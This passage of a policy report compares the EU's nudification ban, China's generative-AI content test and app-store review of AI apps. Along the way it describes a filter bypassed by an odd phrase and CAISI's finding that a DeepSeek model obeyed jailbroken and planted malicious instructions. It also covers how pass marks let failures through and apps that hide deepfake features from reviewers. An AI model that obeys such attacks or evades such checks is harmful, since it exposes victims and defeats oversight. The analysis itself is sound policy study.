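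The delay has a lasting effect because the duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market when they start, unless a system's design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy management software in 2027 that never goes through the assessment.

The European Parliament and Council justify the postponement mainly by citing late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Missing standards did not delay the nudification ban in the same way, because legislators could specify what they wanted to forbid without first agreeing how to measure bias or accuracy. This is an advantage of an ethical exclusion, and it helps explain why the ban came before the assessments.

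### What counts as a prohibited image

The ban on non-consensual images covers pictures, video, audio and similar material. Four conditions must all hold:

1. The depiction is realistic. It shows the person's face, voice or body in a credible, real-life manner, although the setting may be absurd and the likeness imperfect. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies fall outside.
2. It depicts an identifiable natural person. A nude of somebody who does not exist is legal under this rule.
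3. It shows intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The regulation's preamble specifies the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae.
4. The person has not given valid consent. Consent has to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it has to cover the making of this material. Agreeing to pose for a holiday photograph is not enough.

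Editing an existing intimate picture breaks the rule only if the edit exposes more of the body or changes the nature of the sexual activity, so someone may brighten the picture or replace its background. Under the preamble, doctors may also use such a system for diagnosis or treatment when a patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

These conditions make the ban quite different from a test of offensiveness. Pornography remains legal, as does a painting that shocks everyone who sees it. The preamble describes the prohibited material as sexual violence and lists what the victim loses, including dignity, autonomy and private life. The ban largely meets Simester and von Hirsch's requirement that prohibitions depend on a wrong to somebody, because each condition helps to identify a person whom the image wrongs.

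The conditions also leave out some of the pictures that caused the scandal. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, says the Grok images included fakes of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The preamble exempts realistic, partly nude depictions that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so an ordinary bikini picture is probably outside the ban, even if she finds it humiliating. X's own block on "revealing clothing" is stricter than the law on this point.

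A companion ban, which has a different basis, covers child sexual abuse material even when it is wholly synthetic and shows no identifiable child. One of the preamble's reasons is the danger of normalising sexual violence against children, which is a claim about effects on society. This resembles Devlin's argument, but it also rests on a risk of harm to real children and does not depend on disgust. The ban does not apply where national law provides a defence, as it may for police work or for testing whether a system complies.

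### When the maker of a system is responsible

A photo editor can produce illegal images that its maker never wanted, so the regulation sets out two ways a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) can break the ban. The first is to offer a system whose intended purpose is making such images. The second is to offer a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of how it works and users can obtain them without significant technical modification.

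The preamble suggests safeguards including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and detecting abuse. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or others report.

The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the images. The preamble is less strict and allows state-of-the-art measures that demonstrably prevent them or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider could reasonably call a filter that fails once in every 10,000 attempts a sufficient reduction, but if users made a million attempts a day, a hundred images would get through each day.

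The Commission published draft guidelines on the new prohibitions on 2 December, the day the prohibitions began to apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Providers cannot be sure how much failure the law allows until the final guidelines appear, and probably not until a court has ruled.

The safeguards requirement is nearly the opposite of the European Patent Office's rule on abuse, because even a provider with a respectable purpose must deal with misuse it could have foreseen. A provider might get a patent on an undressing tool by describing it as a tool for fitting clothes, but could not put it on the EU market on that basis if customers could easily use it to undress strangers.

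The rule is harder to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download. The preamble states that safeguards should be reasonable given how the provider releases the system, and mentions open-source releases. Someone who retrains a downloaded model to produce nudes has probably made a significant technical modification, so the original developer would not be responsible. It is much less clear whether deleting a filter from the accompanying code, which may take a minute, counts as a significant modification.

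Users are responsible only if they set out to make the prohibited material. This rule applies to "deployers", a term the Act defines to exclude people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional reasons. A schoolboy who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is therefore probably a matter for criminal law, although the Journal reports that the ban applies to anyone who uses such apps for this purpose. According to the preamble, the same conduct may also be a crime, and the regulation leaves prosecutors free to act.

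### Three products under the test

A website that invites visitors to upload a photograph of a woman and "see her naked" is illegal under the ban. Its output is realistic and shows intimate parts, the woman is identifiable from the photograph, and the site exists only to make such pictures. The owner's only possible defence is that she consented. Many owners ask the visitor to tick a box declaring that the person in the picture agrees, but the preamble calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that person's consent, and a stranger's tick is not evidence of it.

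A general image editor is the difficult case. Suppose its filter refuses "remove her dress", but users discover that an odd phrase about wet fabric produces the image anyway. After Grok, no provider can plausibly call this kind of misuse unforeseeable. If the phrase works repeatedly, the result is reproducible, and typing it does not modify the system. The editor's legality then depends on its safeguards. Its maker would probably be within the law if it used up-to-date filters and closed the gap soon after the first reports, but probably not if it left the phrase working for weeks.

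Deciding this takes testing, much like deciding whether a system has crossed a capability threshold. Someone has to try many prompts, count the failures and compare the result with what other companies achieve.

The third product is a text model that can help someone plan a biological attack. It produces no images of people, so the nudification ban does not apply. The eight older prohibitions do not cover it either, since it does not rank people or analyse their faces, and need not manipulate its user. Article 5 therefore does not prohibit it, even if its maker knows what it can do. However, the Act separately requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address biological and other large-scale risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

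Biological assistance isn't prohibited simply because nobody put it on the list. Legislators could use the same drafting technique to forbid systems that foreseeably and reproducibly give serious help with a biological weapon and lack adequate safeguards. But regulators would find such a rule much harder to apply than the nudification ban, because anyone can recognise a nude, while judging whether an answer gives serious help with a pathogen takes specialists, who may disagree.

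### The case for a ban and the objections to it

The main argument for banning the tool is that remedies after the fact come too late. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on the first day that removing content after the damage is done, or being open about its origin, is nowhere near enough. Her statement appears in Romanian in *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's negotiations, told TechCentral.ie that now "we are stopping it at source," whereas victims previously had to seek a remedy after discovering an image.

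This is especially persuasive for nudification. A victim may never find the picture, copies spread faster than platforms delete them, and a dedicated undressing tool has almost no legitimate use to weigh against the damage. TechCentral.ie also reports research finding that 99 per cent of deepfake pornography targets women, so women bear nearly all of the harm. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, defends the ban more modestly in Entrevue. He expects it to make such images harder to create and to force large companies, at least, to think more about safeguards.

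One could object that the ban was rushed, since only about two months separated its first official drafts from the May agreement. The Commission issued its draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply, so companies had to design their safeguards without them. But Cuatrecasas notes that the final text sets out the triggering conditions in more detail than either Parliament's or the Council's draft, and the exemptions for art, medicine and consenting adults suggest that the drafters considered what they might ban by accident. From the victims' perspective, the process looks slow, since nearly eleven months passed between the peak of the Grok scandal and the first day of the ban.

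Critics also worry about the burden on victims. *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026), a summary of the debate on the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy, reports two such objections. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, argues that requiring an identifiable person makes it harder for victims, who must show through a name, a face or some other characteristic that the image depicts them. The researcher Silvia Semenzin thinks that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they never gave it.

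The regulation partly matches Semenzin's position, because under its preamble, systems intended for such images should collect and demonstrate consent. This expectation appears only in the preamble, which guides how courts read the law but does not create duties by itself. Luna Sanz's complaint matters most when an image shows a real woman's body without her face, because the woman may recognise herself but be unable to convince anyone else.

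A rule about products has an advantage for victims over a rule about images, because a regulator can test an app with photographs it supplies itself and order the app off the market without any victim having to come forward.

### The first days of the ban

On 2 December, the Commission first asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the availability and spread of nudification apps on their services, and what they were doing to stop it, according to The Brussels Times (2026). It acted under the DSA because these companies distribute or advertise the apps but usually do not make them. The app stores also have their own rules about such apps. The ban itself allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, but news reports of the first day mention no fines.

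Nine of the ten most visited nudification sites in the EU were still online on the first day of the ban, according to tests by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Austria's Green party, summarises the tests. The ten sites had received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide.

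The researchers uploaded a photorealistic picture of a person to each site. None rejected it, eight started to undress the person without requiring payment, and five produced a nude image for free. Nine of the sites mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick.

The researchers had generated the person in their picture with AI, presumably to avoid abusing anybody. The nudes they received therefore depicted no identifiable natural person and, strictly speaking, were not prohibited. This is a weak defence for the sites, which had no evident way of knowing that the woman was not real. The Greens campaigned for the ban and want faster enforcement, but their figures are specific enough for others to check. A count on the first day can't show what the ban will achieve once regulators have had time to investigate.

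Many of those regulators are not ready. UA.News reports that, fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities the Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission had written to national capitals. Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026) points out that it could take legal action against Austria as a last resort.

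The split in supervision between the Commission and national authorities makes these gaps worse. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that run inside the largest platforms, including Grok on X, and systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities generally supervise small sites that run someone else's model, so the most blatant products are likely to come under the least prepared regulators. Where no authority exists, people can still go to court.

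The Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever it is established, but even a well-staffed authority will struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous company outside the EU. The fine may also be small, because the Act caps fines for small firms at the lower of the two limits. A nudification business with annual sales of €1 million would risk at most €70,000.

Enforcement against the sites is easier through the companies that serve them. In the Agora and Indicator tests, eight of the ten sites let visitors log in with a Google account, all ten used the internet services company Cloudflare, and at least five accepted payment through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness wants oversight to cover the whole chain, including payment services. The ban alone does not cover a card network that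 processes subscriptions, because it binds only those who provide or deploy an AI system.

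## China's content test for public AI services

Before a company opens a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it must assess the chatbot's answers against a list of 31 kinds of unacceptable content, ranging from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to disclosing trade secrets. Under the current national standard, at least 90 per cent of the tested answers must contain none of this content. The EU's nudification ban, by contrast, does not state how often a safeguard may fail. The Chinese test is largely an offensiveness test, although the state decides what is objectionable without consulting the public.

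### Who has to file

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven agencies issued together, cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, whether through a chat window or a programming interface. Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and complete a filing with the regulator. The Measures do not define this phrase, but a general chatbot that anyone can ask about politics almost certainly fits it, while a tool that cleans up old sound recordings probably doesn't.

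Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank can therefore give its staff an unfiled model, and a laboratory can train and test any model. A developer that sells only to customers abroad also seems to fall outside the rules. The Measures don't mention the free publication of weights. Someone who runs downloaded weights as a public chatbot in China clearly provides a service, but it is less clear that the developer who posted the weights does.

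A provider that breaks the rules faces penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws don't cover the violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. For services that reach China from abroad, the internet regulator can have other authorities take "technical measures", which presumably means blocking the services.

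A company that has its own model must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. A company whose product directly calls a model that someone else has already filed only has to register with the regulator's local office. Both kinds of product must display the model's name and the filing or registration number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the regulator's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025, so registered applications more than doubled in ten months.

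More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million*.

The official totals count only approved services, so the rejection rate can't be calculated from them. Even that rate would miss part of the test's effect, because a company whose chatbot fails will usually retrain it or add a filter and try again. The version that finally appears on the register may behave quite differently from the one that failed.

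### The 31 risks

The first detailed version of the test was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. The committee told providers to assess their services against the document and submit an assessment report when they filed.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard with almost the same name, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended and not compulsory in itself. But one of its stated purposes is to support filing and registration, so a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it. Several of the companies that take the test helped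 to draft the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The table groups the risks as the standard does.

| Category | Risks | What it includes | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
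| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Danger to health, unauthorised use of a likeness, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine, counselling and finance | 20 |

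The list mixes offence with harm. The seven risks in the fourth category each involve a victim, which is roughly what Simester and von Hirsch require of a prohibition. The victim of "harming the national image" is the state. Each of the first four categories ends with a catch-all, such as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so a provider can't treat the list as complete.

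### How the test works

The assessment begins with the training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy", a term that covers the first four categories in the table. People check at least 4,000 items of each type of data the company uses, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent of them must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must be clean.

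The company then tests the finished model.

1. It writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might draw out bad content. The bank must cover all 31 risks, every type of output and every language the service supports, and the company must update it at least monthly.
2. It draws at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and people judge the answers. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks. At least 90 per cent must pass.
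3. It tests at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions using software, such as keyword filters and classification models (programs that sort text or images into categories). The pass mark is again 90 per cent.
4. It draws at least 300 questions from a separate bank of 500 or more that the model ought to refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent.
5. It draws at least 300 questions from a third bank, also of 500 or more, that the model ought to answer. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

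Missing any one of these marks makes the model non-compliant.

The fifth step keeps a company from passing the test with a chatbot that refuses every request. Such a chatbot would do well in the second and third steps, since a polite refusal contains no subversion and defames nobody. The questions a chatbot must answer cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health, so a company can't simply have its chatbot refuse to discuss Chinese politics. A question about how the national legislature works presumably belongs in the third bank, and the chatbot has to answer it without saying anything on the list.

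These pass marks have not changed since 2024, but some of the surrounding rules have. TC260 required separate scores of 90 per cent from human judges, keywords and classification models, and the current standard merges the last two. TC260 also required providers to act against users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, whereas providers now set and announce their own limits. The current standard no longer includes a check on chip supply or an explicit duty to build only on filed foundation models. It adds rules for models that run on phones or other devices, and a duty to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

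The 2024 document allowed a provider to run the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. If it did the work in-house, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts had to sign the report. Under the current standard, the provider still builds the question banks and writes the procedures for spotting each risk, so it has considerable influence over how hard its test is. Regulators and outside evaluators may also use the standard, and the Interim Measures require companies to explain their models and training data during inspections.

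### What a 90 per cent pass mark lets through

Suppose a company spreads 1,000 questions evenly over the 31 risks, about 32 for each. If its model answers every question on three risks badly and all the others well, it gives about 97 bad answers, scores just over 90 per cent and passes. If it also answered every question on a fourth risk badly, it would give about 129 bad answers and fail. The standard sets no pass mark for individual risks, so a model that fails completely on three of them could still pass both of these samples.

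The real quotas allow more than this. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company may distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. If it gives 20 questions to each of the 14 risks in the last three categories, each of those risks makes up 1 per cent of a 2,000-question bank and about ten questions in the sample. A model could then fail every question on nine of these risks, including privacy, defamation and danger to people's health, and still pass about 19 random draws in 20, provided it made no other mistakes.

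Political and discriminatory content is harder to get through because it also appears in the refusal test, which need not cover the other 14 risks at all. With 300 questions spread evenly over the 17 political and discrimination risks, each risk gets about 18, but the model may wrongly answer only 15 in total. It can't pass while complying with every request on even one of them. (It might if the company gave one risk the minimum of 20 questions in a bank of 500, since only about 12 of those would be drawn.)

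The image editor that undresses people could pass China's content test, even though its pictures are obscene, use someone's likeness without permission and invade her privacy, which are three separate risks on the Chinese list. If the bank contained the minimum number of questions on those risks, an editor that failed all of them would produce only about 45 bad answers in 1,000. It would usually pass the refusal test as well, for the reason in the brackets above. A website that only undressed people should fail, because the assessor would struggle to find questions that it answered acceptably.

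The arithmetic is less alarming in practice because the test questions are deliberately hostile and most users' questions are not. A model that scores 90 per cent will therefore give bad answers to far fewer than a tenth of ordinary requests. Passing the test also does not make bad content lawful, and under Article 14 of the Interim Measures a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. But an average score is a poor guide to what a malicious user can get, because that user will repeatedly target the model's weak spots.

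### Dangers missing from the list

A polite chatbot that explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen would probably do well on this test. The standard's list of 31 risks doesn't mention biological weapons or help with cyberattacks. The closest entries are endangering national security, promoting terrorism, endangering someone's health and the catch-all for illegal content. A company could write test questions about pathogens under any of these, but the standard doesn't require it.

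Even if the company did write such questions, the scoring would give them little weight. Every bad answer counts the same, so a usable recipe for a pathogen counts against the model no more than a rude generalisation about people from Henan. The standard also does not require specialists in biology to judge the answers.

Deception and loss of control are even harder to test in this format. The standard penalises false and inaccurate content, but it assesses one answer at a time. Testing for deception requires comparing what a model tells people with what it does, or how it behaves when it appears to be under observation with how it behaves otherwise. Testing whether it would copy itself or resist correction requires giving it tools and time. The standard's security provisions cover attacks on the model, such as data theft and injected instructions, but not attacks the model might help carry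 out.

In 2024, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. This warning came with no test questions or pass mark. It does not appear in the May 2024 draft of the national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), or in the final version. One plausible reason is that it was only a warning, and a standard needs requirements that an assessor can check.

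China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the possibility that people lose control of AI. The framework is not binding, and a company can complete its filing without showing that its model is safe in either respect. Some developers and regulators elsewhere use capability thresholds for such dangers.

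An American evaluation gives some idea of how Chinese models perform on other hazards. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published results for three models from DeepSeek, whose chatbot is open to the Chinese public. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. When the models carried out tasks as agents, R1-0528 was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

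CAISI has an interest in the results, since it belongs to a department that promotes American technology, and the commerce secretary presented them as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. It also ran downloaded copies of the models on its own servers, so it did not test any filters that DeepSeek puts around its service in China. The evaluation came out before the current standard took effect. Still, the gap between 94 and 8 per cent is too wide for CAISI's interest alone to explain. It suggests that a developer can satisfy China's content test with a model whose own safeguards are easy to get round.

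### Ethics review during development

China is also building an earlier gate. On 3 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI research and development. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the measures build on general ethics review rules from 2023, which made institutions primarily responsible for reviewing themselves.

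Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published an English translation of the draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. According to CSET's summary, companies, universities and others that create AI systems must set up an ethics committee or pay for an outside one, and the committee must confirm that the technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. Under the final version, reviewers are to focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

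Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts, as an official explanation in China Electronics News sets out:

- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

The developer's own committee, or an outside service centre, reviews the project first. The developer then applies for a second review. Centrally owned enterprises and central government bodies apply to the relevant ministry, and other developers apply to the local authorities. A panel of experts checks whether the first opinion followed the rules and was reasonable, and replies within 30 days. The committee considers that reply and makes the final decision. It then reviews the project again, generally at least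 every six months, and the process starts over if the ethical risks change significantly.

This covers some of what the content test leaves out. It applies to development, so a company can't avoid it just by keeping a system away from the public, and the third category is at least close to the worry about losing control of autonomous systems. The list doesn't include help with biology or hacking. A chatbot that gives such help would probably need a second review anyway, but only because it can influence public opinion. The experts might then ask about pathogens, or they might consider only the chatbot's influence on public opinion.

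The system is too new to judge by results. In May 2026 the ministry launched a pilot in the provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks that prompted it. The system's effectiveness will depend largely on whether a committee that works for the developer is willing to refuse approval.

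### Censorship and systematic testing

Many people outside China see the content test as political censorship, and the documents contain good evidence for this. CSET's introduction to the 2024 draft describes the draft's main purpose as keeping AI systems from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. The keyword requirements support this reading, since a company's library needs at least 200 entries for each risk under "socialist core values", 100 for each kind of discrimination, and none for the remaining risks. The political risks also get a second test through the refusal bank. The requirement to answer questions about China's system and history goes further than ordinary censorship, because companies must build chatbots that discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

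The test is also probably the most systematic that any state applies to chatbots before public release. The sample sizes and pass marks are public, and both people and software check the answers. The test also limits needless refusals, which a regulator concerned only with blocking content would have no reason to do. Companies must reassess the model after important updates. The EU has nothing comparable for an ordinary chatbot. Many of the listed risks would be uncontroversial elsewhere, and CSET accepts that algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, among others, are widely recognised internationally.

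The two readings are compatible because one is mostly about the list and the other about the method. A government that wanted to test whether AI systems help with cyberattacks could keep the random sampling, the human judges and the limit on refusals, but it would have to replace the list and the single average score. It would probably also want to write the questions itself and keep them secret, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them.

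CSET doubts, in its introduction to the final text from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, that China can enforce the stricter requirements when its AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. The filing offices approved or registered 357 services and applications in September and October 2026. At that rate, officials may read the companies' reports much more often than they test the chatbots.

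## How app stores and OpenAI handle offensive AI products

Apple and Google both reject apps from their stores for content they consider offensive. The companies set these private release gates themselves and apply them in most of the world at once. AI companies make similar decisions about their own products. OpenAI's decision to shelve its plan to let ChatGPT write erotica is unusually well documented.

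### The stores' rules on offensive apps

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* forbid content that is offensive, upsetting, "in exceptionally poor taste, or just plain creepy". Examples include pornography, realistic torture and mean-spirited remarks about religion or race. For other cases, Apple describes the line by quoting a Supreme Court justice: "I'll know it when I see it". This is a very pure test of offensiveness, because Apple can reject an app for poor taste even if the app wrongs nobody.

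Google Play's rules are more specific. *Broken Promises*, a January 2026 report by the American watchdog Tech Transparency Project, quotes a ban on apps that degrade or objectify people, including any that "claim to undress people or see through clothing". The ban covers such apps even when they are presented as pranks. Google also bans AI-generated sexual content made without consent and requires developers of generative AI apps to prevent prohibited material, according to International Business Times Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools*. Like the EU's nudification ban, this requirement makes developers responsible for what their users can produce.

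Apple treats offence and harm differently when developers distribute iPhone apps outside the App Store, which they can do in the EU and Japan. It still checks those apps, but against a shorter set of rules. The April 2026 version of that set included the rule on physical harm but left out most of the rule on offensive content.

A chatbot that politely explains how to grow a pathogen doesn't break rules against offensive content. Apple could reject it for risking physical harm, but that rule's examples are things like medical apps, drug dosages and drunk driving, so a reviewer has little reason to ask about pathogens.

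### What a reviewer sees

Apple reviews every app and update, according to its *App Review* page. Developers must submit a finished app with its servers running, give the reviewer a login or a full demonstration mode, and explain any feature that isn't obvious. Apple describes its reviewers as experts and also scans apps for malware.

App review works reasonably well for a game, whose scenes already exist when the reviewer opens it. An image generator's output depends on what the user types, so a reviewer who never asks it to remove someone's top won't discover that it can. According to a rejection notice on Apple's developer site, developers should not submit apps with any service that "could be used to create" objectionable content. Taken literally, that would exclude nearly every photo editor and chatbot. Reviewers presumably judge an app by its marketing and whatever they happen to try.

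A developer who disagrees with a rejection can reply to Apple's reviewer or appeal to its App Review Board. Google has its own appeals process, and both companies judge their own decisions. A woman whose picture someone has altered with an app can report the app, but she has no part in the review.

### Nudification apps in both stores

The Tech Transparency Project tested the rules twice in 2026. Its researchers uploaded AI-generated photographs of clothed women who do not exist, then asked each app to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies. They used only free features, but if an app had none, they could include it in their count based on the templates it advertised. The table combines the January report with the April follow-up, *Dangerous by Design*.

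| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of apps | Searches for "nudify" and "undress", plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | Top ten results for seven search terms |
| Undressing apps in Apple's store | 47 | 18 of 46 tested |
| Undressing apps in Google's store | 55 | 20 of 49 tested |
| Downloads worldwide | 705 million | 483 million |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million |
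| Removals afterwards | Apple 27 (28 by its own count), Google 31 | Apple 15, Google 7 |

The 705 million downloads cover every use of the apps, many of which are popular face-swapping or video apps, so the figure doesn't measure how many people set out to undress someone. The watchdog also counted apps that produced only bikini pictures, which the EU's ban probably allows. The April share of about 40 per cent applies only to the top search results for words like "deepnude".

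According to the April findings, Apple's store displayed advertisements for undressing apps above the results of three searches, and both stores suggested search terms that led to more of them. Thirty-one of the apps had age ratings that made them available to minors.

The rules had some effect once outsiders supplied a list of apps. Google removed 31 apps within hours of telling CNBC that it was reviewing them. Two apps that had produced nudes in January, DreamFace and RemakeFace, produced only bikini pictures when the researchers tried again. Apple reversed two of its January removals, according to Stevie Bonifield of The Verge.

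An academic audit suggests that the watchdog found only part of the problem. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) manually tested 155 face-swapping apps that market themselves as harmless fun. Of these, 109 could make sexual images of a person without consent, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. Another 16 refused some attempts but not all. Zeng told Indicator that neither the developers nor the stores took the necessary precautions. A store that looks mainly for apps advertising an undressing feature will miss most of these apps.

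### Apps that change after approval

Some developers hide prohibited features from reviewers. In August 2026, Apple removed the image editor Kromix after *Wired* asked about it. Kromix's advertisements on Meta's platforms had used a deepfake resembling a prominent American politician. Apple said that Kromix seemed to have added the prohibited features after passing review, according to dpa-AFX's *Apple Removes Kromix AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Concerns* (2026).

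In November, Wired and the research group AI Forensics described a network of more than 400 apps and websites that systematically hid sexual deepfake features. One app, Viefur, looked like a tool for dressing pets in human clothes. Apps in the network could load a hidden menu of sexual deepfake templates depending on the user's location, language and device. One trigger seems to have been installing the app through an advertisement for the hidden feature, so a reviewer who opened the app normally would have seen only the pets. Apple removed 19 apps after Wired contacted it. Google had already removed most of those in its store, according to International Business Times Australia.

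Apple had tightened its rules in two ways a few weeks earlier, according to Rechsteiner (2026) in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*. Developers whose apps carry user-generated content must now actively prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. A new rule, 2.5.19, allows Apple to expel developers who disguise an app's purpose during review. Sherman (2026), who campaigns against both companies, calls the update little more than empty talk in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, since the old rules already prohibited these apps. The complaint is fair with regard to the wording. The stores had trouble finding the apps, and a clearer prohibition doesn't help with that unless the threat of expulsion deters developers.

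### Demands to remove Grok and X

In January 2026, after Grok had produced images on X that digitally undressed women and children, three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores. Neither company did. X restricted Grok's image editing, and the Grok app refused to undress anyone when the Tech Transparency Project tested it for an April report.

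The same report describes a small app called Uncensored AI, which used Grok to make its pictures and did produce a topless image. The developer, in Tokyo, said he'd had "no idea" that Grok could do this. An app store reviews apps one at a time, so it can punish the small developer while the company that supplies the underlying model stays in the store.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent legal demands in July to remove eight apps from Apple's store and five from Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (2026).

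People use X mostly for other things and would lose all of them if the stores removed it, which is a respectable reason to treat it differently from a dedicated undressing app. But the stores' rules contain no exemption for large or useful apps. A small developer that caused the same scandal would almost certainly have lost its listing.

### OpenAI's plan for erotica

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. PurePC's *Nowa polityka OpenAI. ChatGPT będzie mógł generować treści erotyczne* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for people without mental health problems. The company also said it now had better tools for detecting users in distress and wanted to "treat adult users like adults".

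OpenAI announced its erotica plan two months after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. When critics attacked the plan, Altman replied that OpenAI isn't the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

OpenAI then postponed the feature repeatedly:

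- **December 2025.** Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, moved the target to the first quarter of 2026. Divya (2025), in *OpenAI May Roll Out ChatGPT Adult Mode In 2026*, reports that the launch depended on reliable age checks. Altman had also issued a "code red" memo telling teams to concentrate on the core product, according to Shrivastava, in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*.
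- **March 2026.** OpenAI delayed the feature again without giving a new date. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said that other work mattered to more users and that "getting the experience right will take more time".
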